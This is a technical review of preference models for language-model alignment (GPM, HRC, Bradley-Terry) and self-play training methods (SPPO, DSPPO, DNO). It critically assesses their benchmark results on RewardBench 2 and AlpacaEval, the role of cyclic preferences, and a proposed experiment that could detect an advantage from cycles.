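Larger versions give each answer several pairs of numbers, or planes, and add up the products, using weights for each plane that another part of the network computes from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough planes GPM can represent any set of pairwise preferences. Five answers still need only five readings, because the comparisons are simple arithmetic.

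The trained version is more restricted because it fixes every vector's length at one to keep training stable. With a single plane, the three log-odds around a cycle must then be proportional to the sides of a triangle, so none can exceed the sum of the other two. The A-B-C example breaks this rule because 2.20 exceeds 1.39 + 0.41. A second plane solves the problem by giving each vector somewhere to put the rest of its length. If all the vectors point the same way in that plane, it has no effect on the preferences.

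### HRC: a score plus a cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the one-plane GPM also cannot represent a cycle of three answers together with a fourth that beats them all. The fourth answer beats only answers whose arrows lie within half a turn on one side of its own, and arrows within the same half-turn form a ranking, not a cycle.

Two planes are enough for such a case, with the cycle in one and the dominant answer's advantage in the other. Huang and colleagues claim that for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle to which no dominant answer can be added. Their proof uses a cycle whose arrows have the same pattern in every plane. This example doesn't establish the claim, because longer arrows in one plane would produce the same preferences and leave the other planes free. A cycle can rule out a dominant answer only if its exact win rates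 can't be represented in fewer planes.

Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) gives each answer both a score and a vector:

log-odds that y beats y' = r(y) − r(y') + the GPM product of the two vectors.

The design follows from a theorem by Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), which splits any set of preferences into a ranking and a remainder. An answer's score is its average log-odds against all the answers, itself included. In the A-B-C example, the scores are 0.60 for A, −0.27 for B and −0.33 for C. Subtracting the differences between these scores leaves a cycle in which each answer beats the next by the same log-odds, 1.33, or a 79% win rate. The example is an even game of rock-paper-scissors with a small advantage for A. Three evenly spaced vectors in one plane can represent that game, so HRC fits the example with one score and one plane even when all the vectors have length one.

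Training does not guarantee this clean split. The vector part contains no ranking only if the vectors average to zero, and the loss does not require that. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues measured an average of (0.13, −0.51), about half the length of a single vector. They acknowledge that the vector part may have learned some of the ranking.

### Can the models learn a cycle?

Zhang and colleagues built preference cycles from UltraFeedback, whose answers have separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They chose three answers to a prompt and decided each comparison by a different criterion, so that the results formed a loop. GPM correctly predicted 100% of the comparisons in all four data sets built this way, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data correctly predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%.

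A ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model could score at most 67%. Three of its four results came fairly close to that, although the GPM paper describes its performance as no better than random guessing. GPM's perfect accuracy also needs some caution, because the test reused the training data set with different pairs of answers. The result shows that GPM can store a cycle, but gives less evidence that it would recognise one in answers to a new prompt.

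Huang and colleagues added a fourth answer that was better than the other three on every criterion. Three of the six pairs now include this dominant answer, and the other three form the cycle. Accuracy rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the dominant answer, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC reached 75% sooner than a two-plane GPM and ended with higher accuracy. The one-plane GPM failed to learn the cycle, as the theory predicts.

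This is good evidence that HRC represents mixed preferences better than GPM does, but it is a weak argument for replacing a scalar reward. A policy trained on a scalar reward would also give the dominant answer, as in Liu, Long and colleagues' example of a fourth answer that beats all three answers in a cycle.

### Accuracy on ordinary comparisons

Huang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry, GPM and HRC models on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on a benchmark introduced in *RewardBench 2* (2025). In five of its six parts, a model must pick the one good answer out of four. The sixth, Ties, has questions with many correct answers. A model should prefer all of them to the wrong ones without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

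| Preference model | Starting from Gemma-2B | Starting from Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| GPM, one plane | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| GPM, two planes | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| HRC, score and one plane | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| HRC, score and two planes | 57.12% | 70.67% |

HRC's largest lead over Bradley-Terry is 0.85 points, with Llama. It scored almost four points higher on both factual accuracy and staying focused on the question, but more than four points lower on mathematics. The standard error of each average is about 1.2 points. Changes to HRC's design had effects of similar size. Letting the vectors vary in length lowered the one-plane Llama model's score by 0.97 points but raised the two-plane model's by 0.58, to 71.25%, higher than any figure in the table.

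Huang and colleagues emphasize the Ties subset, where the larger HRC model scored 74.51%, compared with 73.53% for both Bradley-Terry and the two-plane GPM. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), 1,763 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts are outside Ties, which leaves 102, so HRC's lead is one prompt. A scalar reward can also represent a tie by giving two answers the same score.

The benchmark could not reveal an advantage on cycles, because each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, and a ranking is enough to represent that. If a more flexible model does better, the reason must be something else, such as easier training.

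GPM's earlier seven-point lead over Bradley-Terry on the original RewardBench seems to have come mostly from a weak Bradley-Terry baseline. Zhang and colleagues reported 82.29% for their best GPM based on Gemma-2B and 74.85% for Bradley-Terry. When Huang and colleagues retrained both kinds of model, the best GPM scored 80.99% and Bradley-Terry 79.76%.

### One algorithm, three preference models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPM, a cycle-capable preference model, leads to a better policy than Bradley-Terry. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with SPPO and changed only the preference model. After three rounds, the policy trained with the smaller GPM had a raw win rate of 45.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 42.1% for the one trained with Bradley-Terry. Adjusting for length reversed the order, to 36.1% for GPM and 40.0% for Bradley-Terry. The order also reversed with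 the larger preference models, and with both sizes when the group replaced win rates with log-odds in the SPPO loss. In all four comparisons, the GPM policy wrote longer answers and had the higher raw win rate, which is the figure Zhang and colleagues emphasise.

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with HRC included. They used SPPO's public settings, five answers per prompt and three rounds, again with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy. GPM and HRC both had two planes. The last row for each size also includes a new training schedule. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

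| Size of preference model | Preference model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None (starting policy) | 33.1% | 29.9% | 8.07 |
| 2 billion | Bradley-Terry | 40.1% | 40.9% | 8.08 |
| 2 billion | GPM | 40.3% | 42.1% | 7.70 |
| 2 billion | HRC | 43.0% | 43.6% | 8.11 |
| 2 billion | HRC with new schedule | 44.8% | 46.8% | 8.24 |
| 8 billion | Bradley-Terry | 40.6% | 43.7% | 7.99 |
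| 8 billion | GPM | 41.1% | 41.2% | 7.55 |
| 8 billion | HRC | 40.6% | 44.6% | 8.21 |
| 8 billion | HRC with new schedule | 41.9% | 44.7% | 7.86 |

Unlike Bradley-Terry, GPM can represent cycles, but the policies trained with them did about equally well on AlpacaEval, and GPM's did worse on MT-Bench with both sizes of preference model. HRC did better than either with the small preference model, leading Bradley-Terry by almost three points on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. With the larger one, the lead shrank to 0.1 and 0.9 points. The standard error on AlpacaEval is up to 1.7 points, so only the results for the small model suggest a benefit.

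It is also hard to attribute that benefit to cycles. The small HRC model was about 14 points less accurate than the large one on RewardBench 2, but it produced the better policy on AlpacaEval. If SPPO were exploiting real cycles in the preferences, a more accurate model of those preferences should have helped.

### A schedule that plays down the cycle

Huang and colleagues call the method with the new schedule dynamic self-play preference optimisation (DSPPO). It uses the SPPO loss but changes the preferences each round. In round t, the program multiplies HRC's score difference by 1 + c/√t and its vector part by 1 − c/√t. This is meant to teach the policy general quality first and bring in the cyclic part gradually. With c = 1, the setting used in the table, the weights are as follows.

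| Round | Weight of the score | Weight of the vector part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The first round is therefore ordinary training on a scalar reward, and the vector part never reaches half its normal weight. Huang and colleagues prove that the average policy approaches the equilibrium of the full game at a rate of 1/√T, but their result depends on the weights returning to one, and they are still far from one after three rounds.

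The schedule raised the AlpacaEval score by 1.8 points with the small preference model and 1.3 with the large one. Its best result thus came from using less of the information that only a cycle-capable model has. The schedule also strengthens preferences between clearly better and worse answers, which acts much like a larger step size. Testing a Bradley-Terry model with its scores multiplied by 2, 1.71 and 1.58 would show how much of the gain comes from this effect alone, but Huang and colleagues report no such run.

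Their test of different values of c, with the larger preference model, supports this reading. Ordinary SPPO (c = 0) scored 40.6% on AlpacaEval. Setting c = −1, which starts with the vector part alone, gave 38.7%. Setting c = 2 gives the vector part a negative weight in all three rounds, which reverses the cycles used in training. The policy then scored 40.2%, 0.4 points below ordinary SPPO. Reversing the cycles should have lowered the score more if their direction mattered much on this benchmark.

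Huang and colleagues checked their judge more carefully than most groups do. One person agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 442 of 500 pairs of answers, and two other GPT models ranked the policies in the same order. However, the check with the other GPT models compared Bradley-Terry under SPPO with HRC under the new schedule, as did a test on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, in which HRC led by 52.2% to 48.8%. Neither result separates the effect of the preference model from that of the schedule.

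### DNO repeated by another group

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt practical DNO from its published description. They ran the experiments in 2024 at the software company Synopsys, and they know of no earlier independent version. GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers and scored all the candidates. It also judged the AlpacaEval comparisons, where it was also the main opponent, so the figures cannot be compared with those in other papers.

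After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for DPO on a fixed data set. A weaker model, Mistral 7B, went from 6.8% to 18.4%. The recipe can therefore produce large gains on this kind of benchmark with other starting models.

Tsai and colleagues then changed one part of the procedure at a time, in a separate set of runs.

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
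|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's answer won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| Teacher's answer always counted as the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |

Each change lowered the length-controlled win rate by six to nine points. The run without earlier pairs started from a different checkpoint, and its win rate was ten points lower than that of a run from the same checkpoint. Pairs in which the student's answer is preferred matter more as training continues. By the third round, the student's answer beat the teacher's in 7,602 of the new pairs and lost in 6,057.

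The raw win rates hardly changed, except when the program kept only the teacher's wins. Most of the apparent benefit therefore depends on the statistical adjustment for length, and the full procedure produced the longest answers. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge they have not validated the adjustment for answers this long. In the main experiment, Llama's average answer grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters and Mistral's from 1,375 to 7,506.

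Other features of the study make small differences hard to interpret. Every figure comes from a single training run. The two learning rates Tsai and colleagues tried gave win rates 5 to 10 points apart against an older GPT-4 model, a gap as large as the differences in the table. Their version of SPPO ended slightly below the starting model, although the original SPPO experiments showed large gains. They sensibly draw no conclusion about SPPO from this, but it shows how much a comparison between methods can depend on tuning.

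Using GPT-4o as both teacher and judge may also have inflated the gains. Tsai and colleagues cite Li and colleagues, who found that judges favour models trained on the judges' own output, with an average effect of about 24% when the same model judges and generates the training data. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the scorer during training, the student kept 62% of its gain. The other 38% may have been lost because GPT-4o scores answers more accurately, or because its students learn to produce answers it favours. A high score on AlpacaEval can also reflect a weakness in the judge, since Zheng and colleagues, whom Tsai and colleagues also cite, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% with a program that returned the same specially written text to every prompt.

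### Why the DNO results say nothing about cycles

As in the original DNO experiments, the judge gave each answer one score, so the pairs for any prompt are consistent with a single ranking. Each round used different prompts, so adding pairs from earlier rounds could not complete a cycle either. If GPT-4o would have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in direct comparisons, the scoring removed that cycle before training.

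A scalar reward could have represented every comparison that the policy saw for a given prompt. The gains must therefore come from the other parts of the recipe, such as new answers in each round, strong teacher answers and the choice of pairs. In one of the group's tests, the student wrote only one answer per prompt, so each prompt had two candidates, too few for a cycle under any judge. The final win rate was still 44.9%, compared with 43.9% for five student answers.

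Tsai and colleagues say that the handling of intransitive preferences "was not tested". Any experiment with a judge that scores answers also fails to test it, whatever the algorithm.

### One opponent is not enough

Even with a cycle-capable oracle, AlpacaEval would be the wrong test of an advantage on cycles, because it measures the win rate against one fixed opponent, ν. Each answer y therefore has a single score, P(y beats ν), and a policy's result is the average score of its answers. A policy can maximise this average without mixing answers, and a reward model trained to predict the score would be sufficient for training it.

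The A-B-C example shows how misleading such a result can be. The table gives the win rates of three policies against opponents that always give the same answer.

| Policy | Opponent gives A | Opponent gives B | Opponent gives C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (scalar reward) | 50% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Always C | 60% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Nash policy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A benchmark whose opponent gives B would rank the scalar-reward policy far above the Nash policy. If the opponent gave A instead, the benchmark would rank "always C" first, although that policy has the worst guarantee of the three. The Nash policy wins half the time against every opponent here, and its advantage appears only in the last column. Adding a second or third opponent helps only if one of them exploits the weakness of the policy being tested.

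How a benchmark generates answers can also hide the advantage. Tsai and colleagues used a temperature of 0.001, which makes a model almost always choose its most likely next token, so a policy that had learned to mix answers would lose its guarantee before its answers were judged.

### A test that could show a difference

A better experiment would start with prompts on which preferences cycle. Researchers could sample answers from the starting model, have a judge or a group of people compare every pair in both orders, and keep the triples of answers whose cycle reappears in a second set of votes. Prompts with a clear Condorcet winner would serve as controls.

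They would then train two policies with the same algorithm, starting model, penalty and number of updates. The first would learn from a pairwise preference model, and the second from the same model with its cycles removed. To remove them, the program would average each sampled answer's log-odds against all the samples, itself included, and use the differences between those averages as the new log-odds. In the A-B-C example, the second policy would learn that A beats C 72% of the time instead of 40%. Both policies depend on the same network and data, so a more accurate preference model could not explain a difference between them. A third policy, trained on an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, would show whether the result carries over to the method that developers use.

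Researchers would freeze each policy and train several new rivals to beat it, with equal computing budgets. Each policy's result would be the highest win rate any rival achieves against it, as judged by people or by a model that played no part in training. Researchers should pick the strongest rival on one set of comparisons and measure its win rate on another, so that a lucky pick doesn't inflate the result. The policies would have to answer at the temperature used in training, and several training runs would show how much the results vary by chance.

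If learning from cycles helps, the first policy should be harder to beat on the cyclic prompts and no different on the control prompts. In the A-B-C example with an even reference policy and τ = 0.1, the best rival beats the scalar-reward policy 60% of the time and the regularised equilibrium 52.7% of the time. About 700 comparisons per policy would usually be enough to detect this gap. But if only 8.5% of prompts had such cycles, the rate Xu and colleagues measured for GPT-4-Turbo on similar models, the gap over all prompts would shrink to about 0.6 points. Detecting it would take roughly 100,000 comparisons per policy, far more than the number of prompts in AlpacaEval (805).
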